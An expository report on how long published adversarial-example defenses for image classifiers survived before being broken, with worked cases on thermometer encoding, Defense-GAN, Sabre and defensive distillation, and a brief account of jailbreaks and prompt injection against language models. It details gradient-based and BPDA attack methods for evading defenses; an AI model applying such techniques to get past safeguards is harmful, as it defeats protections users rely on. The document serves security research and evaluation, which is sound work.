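# How long published adversarial defenses stood before they were broken

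## What a defense claims and how it reaches the public

Machine-learning systems can fail on inputs designed to make them fail. A few well-chosen words can get a junk message past a spam filter. Stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories, to label it a speed limit sign. Researchers call such inputs adversarial, and a *defense* is a published method whose authors claim it makes a model resist them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and reports that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective way to find such inputs for neural networks.

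The first attempts at defenses had been made by 2014, and many later papers showed that published defenses did not work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Defenses lasted anywhere from days to years.

### One altered photograph

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A neural network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, rather than "gibbon". No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, which is the smallest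 step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Researchers write that limit as ε (epsilon). An *adversarial example*, for images, is an input x′ that stays within ε of a natural image x at every pixel and that the model nevertheless puts in the wrong class. With f for the model and y for the correct class, the two conditions are

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, and f(x′) ≠ y.

This measure, the largest change to any pixel, is called the max-norm, or ℓ∞. Other papers limit the Euclidean size of the change (ℓ₂) or the number of pixels changed (ℓ₀).

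A small change to each pixel can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A network computes weighted sums of its inputs. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel value by ε in the direction that moves a sum the wrong way, and the effects add up. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sum moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if the average weight were 0.01, a change of 0.007 per value would shift the sum by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

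To find the right directions the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error grows as that value rises. The simplest attack takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's output is. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, pull any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the limit. A large share of the attacks on image defenses are versions of this loop with a better choice of L.

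### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model resists attack can be tested only if it specifies which attacks it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers who propose a defense to state a *threat model*: what the attacker wants (any wrong label, or one label in particular), what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. They argue that without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would.

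*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a typical claim of the stronger kind as 95% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can still read the digit after changes of 0.3, but with a limit of 0.5 the attacker could turn every image the same flat grey, and any classifier would have to guess among ten digits. The meaning of a claim therefore depends heavily on this limit, which is written ε. Limiting the attacker to small changes is also wrong for some problems, since someone disguising malware can alter the file heavily as long as the program still does its damage.

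The two usual assumptions about an attacker's knowledge are *white-box* and *black-box* access. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final answer. White-box robustness is the stronger claim, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Even in a black-box setting, security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a replaceable secret, such as a key or freshly drawn random numbers, but may not rely on hiding the method. This assumption is safe for a published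 defense, because the paper describes the method.

Along with its threat model, a defense paper reports *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image defenses, classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. Strictly speaking, robust accuracy should be measured against the worst change that the threat model permits for each image. Finding that change usually takes too much computation, so authors report accuracy against the attacks they ran. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. The second-ranked model, for example, classifies 75.28% of images correctly under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but 73.10% under a further attack that uses an approximate gradient instead of the true one.

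Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the rare failures that an attacker searches for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

The result therefore depends heavily on who runs the attack and how hard they try. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses a thought experiment to explain why such attacks are needed. Suppose a model stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". Tiny changes to the image now leave the output unchanged, so the gradient carries no information and the standard attack fails. Yet the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. An attacker who understands this can train a substitute model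 with a usable gradient and build adversarial examples against it, which often work on the original too.

Researchers who propose defenses have largely accepted that they should test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost none had tried this in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They also found that the attacks these researchers designed against their own defenses were typically incomplete. This is not very surprising, because when an attack fails, the researcher has to work out whether the defense is strong or the attack has a mistake in it, and someone who has just spent months building the defense is badly placed to judge.

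### Defenses for images and for language models

Most image defenses take one of three approaches. *Adversarial training* generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In an early trial on handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, it cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model had been trained on the same attack. *Detection* adds a second classifier that tries to recognise and reject attacked images, but it may also reject some unaltered ones. *Purification* processes each incoming image to try to remove the attacker's changes before the model classifies it.

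Fewer papers offer a mathematical proof that no change within ε can alter the model's output on given images. A correct proof covers only those images, and the best unproven defenses of 2019 appeared far more robust than researchers could then prove any defense to be.

Language models face different attacks. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with causing harm. In a *prompt injection*, as the term is used here, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process for a user, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows them, it may leak that user's data, alter files or send messages that the user never asked for.

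Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat both as instances of the older problem, with the same need for adaptive attacks. But text has no natural ε. The attacker can usually write anything, and the usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the result the attacker wanted. Skilled humans also still routinely outdo automated attacks on language models, whereas for images a short program finds adversarial examples far better than any person could.

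Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense fails, regardless of how much work that takes. In their view, a defense that fails after a day of computing on a cluster of processors does not offer real security. That day of computing is the attacker's *effort*. A defense that takes very little effort to break can still stand for three years if nobody tries.

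### From submission to proceedings

Most of these defenses reach the public as academic papers, and an academic paper comes out in stages.

A defense often first becomes public as a conference submission. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine-learning conference, reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where outsiders can read submissions and reviews before the conference makes a decision. Anyone with an account can post a comment during the discussion period. If the conference rejects the paper, or its authors withdraw it after the deadline, the submitted version stays online.

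Authors can also post a preprint, a version that no referee has approved, on an open server such as arXiv. ICLR permits this even during review. Where a conference keeps submissions confidential, a preprint may be the only public account of a defense for months, and without one, outside researchers have nothing to attack until the accepted paper appears.

Even a paper accepted on its first submission waits months to be presented at a conference. For its 2026 conference, ICLR took submissions until 24 September 2025 and scheduled its decisions for 22 January 2026. The conference, where authors present their work in talks and poster sessions, opened on 23 April, seven months after the deadline, according to AI Scholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*.

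Now suppose the paper was rejected in January. Its authors could revise it and submit it to ICLR 2027, which set a deadline of 25 September 2026 and plans to finish its decisions on 16 December. Instructions for the final version go out in mid-February 2027, nearly seventeen months after the original submission, with the presentation still to come. When an attack appears, the defense will be well over a year older if its age is counted from first submission rather than from its appearance in the proceedings, the conference's published collection of papers.

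ICLR lets authors revise the text, title and supplementary material during the public discussion, so the defense on the poster may differ from the one a critic read in the autumn.

ICLR encourages authors to submit code with their paper but does not require it, and some release it later or only on request. For an attacker, the date the code becomes available can matter more than the date of the paper. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers who tested a group of defenses from ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Old code also stops working. To assemble *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI systems can break defenses unaided, Carlini and colleagues chose 211 varied defense papers with public code, tried for a few hours to run each one, and succeeded with 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing documentation.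 These problems don't show whether a defense was any good, but they can make an unattacked defense harder to attack as it ages.

An attack can appear at any point in this sequence. A critic can post one as a comment while the reviewers are still deciding. Carlini has published one between a paper's acceptance and its presentation, and others appear long after the proceedings. Attacks also exist for a while before the public hears of them. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defenses before submitting their own paper, and offered to share code or adversarial examples so that the teams could check the results.

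The literature on defenses is much larger than the thirty-odd in that count of failures. The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* covered ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that may concern defenses against adversarial examples. Many of these defenses have probably never faced a serious outside attack, so some may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them. The question for this report is how long published defenses stood before someone broke them, and whether that time has changed since 2015.

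## Deciding whether an attack breaks a defense

How long a defense stood depends on which attack counts as breaking it. A *break* is a public demonstration, within the defense's own threat model, that its central claim is false. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. Still, many published attacks can be disputed because the attacker may have exceeded the agreed limits, tested the wrong version of the code, or lowered the defense's accuracy by only a few points.

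### Checking the attack

To break a defense, an attack has to stay within the threat model the defense's authors stated. Suppose they claim robustness to changes with a Euclidean size of at most 1.5, and an attacker succeeds with changes that exceed this size but alter no pixel by more than 0.1. In their evaluation guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call such a result useful research, since it suggests that the defense may have little practical value, but they don't call it a break, because the defense's authors never claimed to resist that kind of change. Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's stated limits when they attacked defenses from ICLR 2018, although they could often have found adversarial examples more easily by exceeding them.

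Authors cannot shelter behind every restriction, however. Athalye and colleagues, like Nasr and colleagues, reject artificial caps on the attacker's computing power.

The attacker also has to test the defense as it was published. Conference papers are short and often omit details, so Carlini and colleagues treat the released code as the definitive description of a defense, and ask authors to release the trained model from their experiments too. Without the code, attackers have to rebuild the defense from the paper, and they may build something weaker. They can check for this by first running the paper's original attack on the rebuilt version. If that reproduces the published accuracy and a new attack then lowers it, the drop is probably due to the new attack rather than a faulty rebuild. Large automated studies can rarely check each defense this carefully. Carlini and colleagues warn that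 a successful attack in *AutoAdvExBench* is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them.

Someone other than the attacker should confirm the result. This is easier than in most sciences because the attacker can share the altered images. Anyone with the defense can then check that the changes are within the limit, run the model and count its mistakes. The defense's authors are the best people to ask, since they know whether the attacker had the right code and settings. But they also have an interest in the result, so I would not count a defense as unbroken just because they refused to check the images.

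### How far accuracy has to fall

Most attacks that pass these checks lower robust accuracy by some amount, and the hard part is to say how much is enough. Write *c* for the robust accuracy that the authors claimed, *a* for the accuracy that remains under the new attack, *n* for clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs), and *u* for the accuracy of the same model without the defense, attacked within the same limit. There are three plausible rules:

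- Overstatement: the claim was too high by some fixed margin *m*, so c − a ≥ m.
- Half of clean accuracy: a < n/2.
- No benefit: the defended model does no better than the undefended one, so a ≤ u.

The overstatement rule follows most directly from the definition of a break because it compares the claim with the result. Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning when they advise that if an attack cuts a claimed 99% to 80%, later papers should report 80%, because the original figure is wrong. The rule's weakness is that someone has to choose how far the result must fall below the claim. Ten percentage points seems reasonable. That margin excludes routine corrections, such as the two points that a further attack took off the second-ranked model on RobustBench, but includes any error large enough to change a reader's opinion of the defense. It works poorly for a defense that loses a point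 or two at a time, as adversarial training has, and is too lenient for a defense that claimed very little.

Carlini and colleagues use the half-accuracy rule in *AutoAdvExBench* to count the defenses that an AI system has seriously weakened. The models in their collection classify an average of 85.8% of unaltered images correctly, so the typical cut-off is about 43%. The rule is easy to apply to dozens of defenses at once, but it doesn't depend on what the authors claimed. One ICLR 2018 paper, on a variant of adversarial training, reported only 16% accuracy under a strong attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute it. Any usable image classifier gets far more than 32% of unaltered images right, so this defense would have counted as broken under the rule on the day it appeared, even though its authors' claim was accurate.

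The no-benefit rule tests whether a defense is worth installing, which is what a user would most want to know. But it is the hardest rule to apply, because the attacker needs a fair comparison model and the defense's paper may not include one.

### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing each colour value in a network's input, normally a single number between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They hoped this would stop many tiny changes from adding up in the way that makes ordinary networks easy to attack. They combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under the strongest white-box attack they knew, up from a previous best of 50%.

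Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Buckman and colleagues had designed their own attack for such inputs and trained the model to resist it. Athalye and colleagues instead used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defense to get the model's output but replaces the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack can still use it to find adversarial examples.

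They first reproduced the accuracy of about 80% under the original attack, with perturbations limited to ε = 0.031. Their own attack reduced it to 30% under the same limit. The original results had already suggested a problem, because adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, and a white-box attack should have done at least as well.

All three rules count this as a break. The claimed accuracy under attack was 79.16%, about 49 points above the actual 30%. Clean accuracy should be at least as high as the claimed figure, so 30% is also less than half of it (at least 39.6%). For the no-benefit rule, the natural comparison is adversarial training without the thermometer encoding, which kept 47% under attack in the same study. Adding the encoding made the model less robust, apparently because the model had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong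 one. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0%, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection.

This break applies only to the CIFAR-10 claim. Buckman and colleagues also reported a gain on MNIST, from 93.20% to 94.30%, but Athalye and colleagues tested each defense only on its harder dataset. I would still call the defense broken, because the gain reported on CIFAR-10 was much larger.

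### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposed a form of purification that uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. The generator is trained on unaltered pictures. For each new image, the defense searches for the generator's closest match, using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and passes that match to the classifier instead of the original. On MNIST, the paper reported accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9% under white-box attacks, depending on the classifier and the attack, compared with 1.7% to 33.1% for the same classifiers without the defense.

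Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could itself produce adversarial examples. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged and the classifier would misclassify it, so in principle the defense had zero accuracy. But the real search is imperfect and shifts the image slightly, which often undoes the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, lowered accuracy only to 55%.

The rules now give different results. The overstatement rule counts a break because the claim was at least 36 points too high. The defense survives the half-accuracy rule by five points, since clean accuracy was close to 100% and the cut-off is therefore about 50%. It also passes the no-benefit test comfortably. The attack allowed a Euclidean change of about 4, and an undefended classifier would get almost nothing right at that limit because it fails after an average change of about 1.45.

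*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes a later attack that settled whether Defense-GAN was broken. The attack used a better search for adversarial examples and left Defense-GAN with 3% accuracy under the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and 5% in a second setting. The preprint first appeared in December 2017, but the passage describing the attack cites Athalye and colleagues' 2018 results, so it must be a later addition.

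| Defense and attack | Claimed | Under attack | Half of clean accuracy | Without the defense | Overstated by 10 points? | Below half? | No benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, BPDA | 79.16% | 30% | at least 39.6% | 47% | yes | yes | yes |
| Defense-GAN, BPDA | 91.6–98.9% | 55% | about 50% | near 0% | yes | no | no |
| Defense-GAN, later attack | 91.6–98.9% | 3–5% | about 50% | near 0% | yes | yes | very nearly |

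The Defense-GAN paper sets no limit on the size of the change in its strongest attack. Taken literally, the paper's claim could not hold, because an attacker with no limit could replace a 3 with a picture of an 8. Athalye and colleagues had to choose a limit themselves. This seems fair to me, since the paper does say that changes should be too small to notice, but the 55% figure depends partly on the limit they chose.

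For measuring delays, I think the overstatement rule should determine when a defense was broken, because a break means that the defense's claim was false. Defense-GAN's central claim was false once an attack cut its accuracy to 55%, even though the defense still helped. This rule will usually give the earliest break date and the shortest delay, so it makes sense to also record the date on which accuracy fell below half and check whether any conclusion depends on which date is used.

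### Sabre and its revisions

The Sabre defense appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. It filters each input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras, who designed it, reported that on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, it cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive releases of the code, each by changing a single line.

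The testing code in the first release applied BPDA to a filter that already had a useful gradient, replacing that gradient with a poor estimate. Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and reran the authors' own attack. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at ε = 0.3, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. On CIFAR-10 it also fell to 0%. The authors accepted this result but said the release had been incomplete.

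They then added a step, missing from the paper, that rounds pixel values. They said it had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out as an unimportant detail. The rounding function came with an artificial gradient that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini had to insert a BPDA wrapper. The attack then succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though on a model that Carlini had trained with their code because they had not supplied one.

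The MNIST result for this version is a good test of the three rules. The attack succeeded on only 21% of digits, so the half-accuracy rule would not count it as a break. But the new step rounded every pixel to black or white, and an earlier paper had reported that this rounding alone limits attacks to a 13% success rate, so Sabre with rounding did worse than rounding alone. When Carlini rounded pixels to the nearest tenth instead, the attack succeeded every time.

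The authors replied that the CIFAR-10 version needed a different adjustment. Carlini asked for it six times in six weeks, appealed to the conference's program chairs, and published on 6 May without it. The authors released new code on 24 and 27 May, with changes to about 300 lines and a trained CIFAR-10 model. The model rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and it appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. On 27 May, Carlini disabled the rounding while searching for adversarial examples, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

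A fourth release followed on 4 June, with no rounding. The authors now said that this code matched the original experiments, which contradicted their earlier statement to Carlini that rounding was necessary and that they had omitted it by accident. The code also did not reproduce the paper's results, since the standard attack raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 100%, while the paper reported 93%. When Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%. The authors did not agree to check the resulting images.

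Their written response also disputed what the paper had claimed. The paper described Sabre as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. The authors explained that "adaptive" meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre itself for future work. They also said their threat model excluded attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini answered that the paper never stated this unusual definition of "adaptive", and that an attacker who can compute a gradient can always ignore it. I agree with Carlini on both points. If authors could narrow a claim after an attack, no defense would ever count as broken. The attacks on Sabre also followed gradients, so even the narrower threat model would have covered them.

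### Does a revision restart the clock?

Every revision could reasonably be treated as a new defense. An old attack may fail against it for good reasons, and Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack must account for any change to the defense. Sabre would then have four separate delays.

Counting each release of Sabre as a separate defense would distort any average, because a single dispute could add several very short survival times to the record. The third release lasted three days at most. Treating all the releases as one defense that survives until the last is broken would have the opposite problem, because authors could lengthen its survival time by editing the code. I would end the original defense's survival time at the first public break, regardless of later revisions. A revision should get its own survival time only if its authors publish it as a new defense, with a description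 and a claim that others can test. None of Sabre's revisions qualifies, since the authors presented each as the defense they had already published.

The main objection is that the first release may have been faulty, in which case Carlini had not yet attacked the published defense. A simple coding error in a release shouldn't count against the method. For Sabre, the dispute is only about a matter of weeks. The attack paper of 6 May covered both the original release and the first revision, and the version the authors finally endorsed came out on 4 June and was also broken.

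### Claims that cannot be true

A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with Sabre without running any code. The Sabre paper plots accuracy on MNIST against the size of the permitted change, and the accuracy it claims at ε = 0.5 is impossible by either available reading of the plot. Carlini puts it at over 60%, while the attack paper quotes an estimate of 92.66%, which the language model GPT-4 read from an image of the paper.

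At this limit an attacker can turn every image flat grey, because a mid-grey pixel has the value 0.5 and no other pixel value is further away than that:

|0.5 − xᵢ| ≤ 0.5 for every xᵢ between 0 and 1.

If an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, the classifier will be right only about one time in ten, whatever label it gives. A reported accuracy of 60% therefore means that the attack in the experiment missed adversarial examples that must exist.

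Sabre accepted the theory but replied that no attack method is guaranteed to find such changes. That reply is irrelevant because an attacker doesn't need to search for a grey square.

The paper contained a second impossible result. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre was right 83.57% of the time with no attack and 95.68% of the time under a 20-step attack. The paper attributed this to the filter removing noise from ordinary recordings too. But an attacker can always change nothing, so accuracy under the best attack can never exceed clean accuracy. Carlini notes that by these figures, leaving the recordings unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one the paper used. A similar paper, accepted by the same conference a year earlier, reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1, an attacker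 can already swap any image for any other.

I don't think such a claim should be given a delay of zero, as if it had never stood, for two reasons. First, the grey square refutes the figure at ε = 0.5 and shows that the experiment was faulty, but it doesn't directly show the accuracy at 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where high robust accuracy is at least possible. Someone still had to run an attack to find out that the true figure was zero. Second, a break has to be public. The reviewers accepted the paper, and other researchers might have relied on it until somebody pointed out the error.

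For some defenses, the delay before a published refutation depends mostly on when a competent reader looked, and very little on how hard the defense was to attack. Carlini estimates that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could have broken these defenses. The record should still count the time until someone publishes a refutation, but it should mark these cases so that an analyst can leave them out.

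## Fixing the publication date and the break date

Measuring how long a defense stood requires choosing a start date and an end date, and most defenses have several possible dates for each. The choice can change the answer a great deal. Defensive distillation, a well-known image defense from 2015, stood for 51 days or 555 days depending on which dates one uses, though all of them are correct.

### Start dates

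A defense's publication date could be the date of its first preprint version, its open submission to a conference such as ICLR, its code release, or its presentation.

The reasons for dating a defense from its preprint are much the same as those for dating it from an open submission. Both make the method and the claim available to anyone who wants to attack them, and the website records the day. But hardly anyone may read an early draft, and some attackers wait for referees to pick out the papers worth attacking. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. If every attacker did this, surviving the months before acceptance would be no evidence of a defense's strength.

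The best argument for measuring the delay from a defense's presentation is that many researchers first hear of the defense then. But a rejected paper has no presentation. An attacker may also break a defense before it is presented, which makes the delay negative. Carlini did this in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020) to a defense built on honeypots (deliberately planted weaknesses).

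The date of the code's release is another possible publication date, since outsiders can then test exactly what the authors tested without the slow work of rebuilding it. But many authors share code privately, which leaves no public date. All thirteen teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues attacked had either released their code or supplied it on request. Some attackers also manage without the authors' code. Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote their own version of the defense they attacked in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Counting from the code's release could therefore leave a defense with no start date, even after someone had broken it.

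### End dates

The break date can be as early as the day the attacker tells the defense's authors about the attack or as late as the day the attacker presents it at a conference, which can be a year or more later.

**Private notice.** Attackers often contact a defense's authors before publishing an attack. Of the thirteen teams that Tramèr and colleagues contacted, twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer the first message. Carlini spent weeks in private correspondence with Sabre's authors. The practice comes from computer security, where advance warning gives a company time to repair a product. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes fooling image classifiers that ran on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and the team warned all three companies before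 publishing. A research paper usually has no users to protect, so notice mainly lets the authors check the attack.

A record of delays should end each delay when the break becomes public, and note the date when the attacker privately notified the defense's authors if someone has published it. Until the break is public, anyone who reads the defense paper finds a claim with no public evidence against it. Attackers also seldom report the date of their first message, and they differ in how long they wait for an answer. The date of private notice does come closest to the day the attack first worked, and an acknowledgment from the defense's authors is strong evidence, arguably better than a referee's approval, because they have every reason to look for mistakes in the attack.

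A critic's public comment on an ICLR submission should count as a break from the day it was posted if it includes altered images, code or a procedure that others can repeat. A comment that only raises a suspicion should not count, even if the suspicion later proves correct.

No verified case has turned up of a review comment breaking a defense before any attack paper did. A thorough search of OpenReview might well find one, since comments are easy to overlook and researchers rarely cite them. Comments are also less permanent than papers. ICLR reports that in November 2025 someone posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. As a result, those comments were deleted and public commenting was frozen, so a critic with a working attack that week would have had to publish it elsewhere.

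Blog posts and code are the quickest ways to publish an attack, and working code is easier to check than a description, but a reliable date can be hard to find. The web page for *Defensive Distillation Attack Code* is undated, although Carlini and Wagner's paper links to their code, which suggests that the two appeared at about the same time. For an undated page, the code repository's history may help, and a copy in a web archive at least shows the latest date the page could have appeared.

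A preprint server records the day an attack paper was submitted and keeps its old versions, so a reader can see what the attacker had shown by then. Many breaks never go beyond a preprint. Carlini said in 2020 that the usual routine after breaking a defense was to write a short paper, post it on arXiv and move on.

The break date could be the date a peer-reviewed attack paper was published. Someone other than the attacker has examined the work by then, which helps if the defense's authors dispute it. But peer review adds several months that have nothing to do with the defense, and a defense would stay on the unbroken list forever if the attacker never submitted the attack to a conference.

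### First public version to first public break

The best default is to count from the first public version of the defense to the first public break, wherever each appeared. This measures how long the defense's claim stood before anyone publicly refuted it.

The default also uses the same kind of date for the defense and the attack. If the delay is measured from the defense's preprint to the attack's conference presentation, it includes the time referees spent on the attack. Measuring from the defense's presentation to the attack's preprint leaves out the time referees spent on the defense. Neither review period has much to do with how well the defense resisted attack.

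A defense's first public version sets the publication date only if it contains the claim that the attack later refutes, since authors sometimes add claims in revision. The break date is the date of the first public demonstration of the attack, even if someone promised one earlier. If referees or the defense's authors confirm the attack months later, the break becomes more certain but its date does not change.

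The record should still list the other dates in separate columns. For example, a company that adopts defenses only after they are presented would want to know how long they last from then on.

### How defensive distillation worked

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and three colleagues described defensive distillation in a preprint dated 14 November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016.

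The defense changes how a network learns but leaves its design alone. An image classifier gives each class a score, zᵢ, and its last layer, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which normally equals 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. To distill a network, the defender first trains one at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images. An image labeled "7" might now be labeled "80% a 7, 20% a 1". The defender then trains a second network on these softer labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using the network.

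Papernot and colleagues hoped that softer labels would keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely, and so remove some of the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. They tested the defense against an attack from their own earlier work, and on one network it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The attack turns selected pixels fully on or off until the network assigns the label the attacker wants, and stops once it has changed more than 112 pixels, about a seventh of an MNIST image of a handwritten digit.

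### Why the attack worked

During training, the softmax divides the second network's scores by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make the scores about 100 times larger in order to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for each image and found that the total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the scores stay large but are no longer scaled down.

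Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct class leads its nearest rival by 5 points. The softmax gives the rival a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to a pixel will move that figure slightly. After distillation the lead might be 500 points. The rival's probability is then about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. It stays zero after any small change to the image, so the gradient is also zero, and any attack that follows the gradient stops. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and offered this as the explanation for the defense's success.

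The original form of their attack used the scores rather than the probabilities, and it failed on distilled networks for a related reason. It gave equal weight to every change in a score, including changes to classes that had no chance of being predicted, and larger scores made this flaw much worse. The attack's designers privately told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probabilities when attacking distilled networks, which Carlini and Wagner note makes no difference to their own results.

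Their main change was to divide the scores by T again before applying the softmax, which restored the gradient. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so any image that fools the adjusted network also fools the real one. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and found they could search for one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which took 768 times less work.

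The new attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of MNIST images with the temperature at 100, the strongest setting. It changed 36 pixels on average, well within the original limit of 112. On a network without the defense, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but there is no sign in it that distillation helped.

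They posted this short paper on 14 July 2016. A longer one, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), followed on 16 August and introduced three stronger attacks, one for each of the usual measures of how much an image has been changed (ℓ₀, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞). In the final text, Carlini and Wagner report that all three succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. They also found that adversarial examples made on an undefended network could fool a distilled one if the undefended network misclassified them with high confidence. An attacker could therefore get past the defense without using its gradients.

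### The authors' response

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* appeared on 19 July 2016, five days after the short attack paper, and reported new results supporting the defense. Papernot and McDaniel, who had also co-authored the defense, tested it against the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack from 2014. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, this attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary MNIST network but less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at a temperature of 100.

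These results are probably correct, but they don't show that the defense withstands the July attack. The fast gradient sign method needs a gradient, and distillation had reduced it almost to zero, so an attacker would expect the method to fail. Papernot and McDaniel did not test or mention the July attack. They may not have seen it when they wrote the report, although they had already been in touch with Carlini and Wagner. To move the break date, they would have had to show that the attack exceeded the defense's limits or that others could not repeat it.

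By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel had accepted that attackers could get past the defense. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) explained that the defense suffered from *gradient masking*, meaning that it hid the gradients attackers use without removing the model's errors. The paper also proposed a variant in which the second network learns to put doubtful images in an extra class for outliers. This variant counts as a new defense with its own publication date. Dating the original defense's break to the 2017 concession instead of to July 2016 would lengthen the delay to about eighteen months.

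### Six delays for one defense

The longer attack paper reached the IEEE symposium the following year. Carlini and Wagner's paper was due to appear there on 22 May 2017, a date that fits the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Agenda* (2017), which has a session on privacy and learning that morning. With two start dates and three end dates, defensive distillation has six possible delays:

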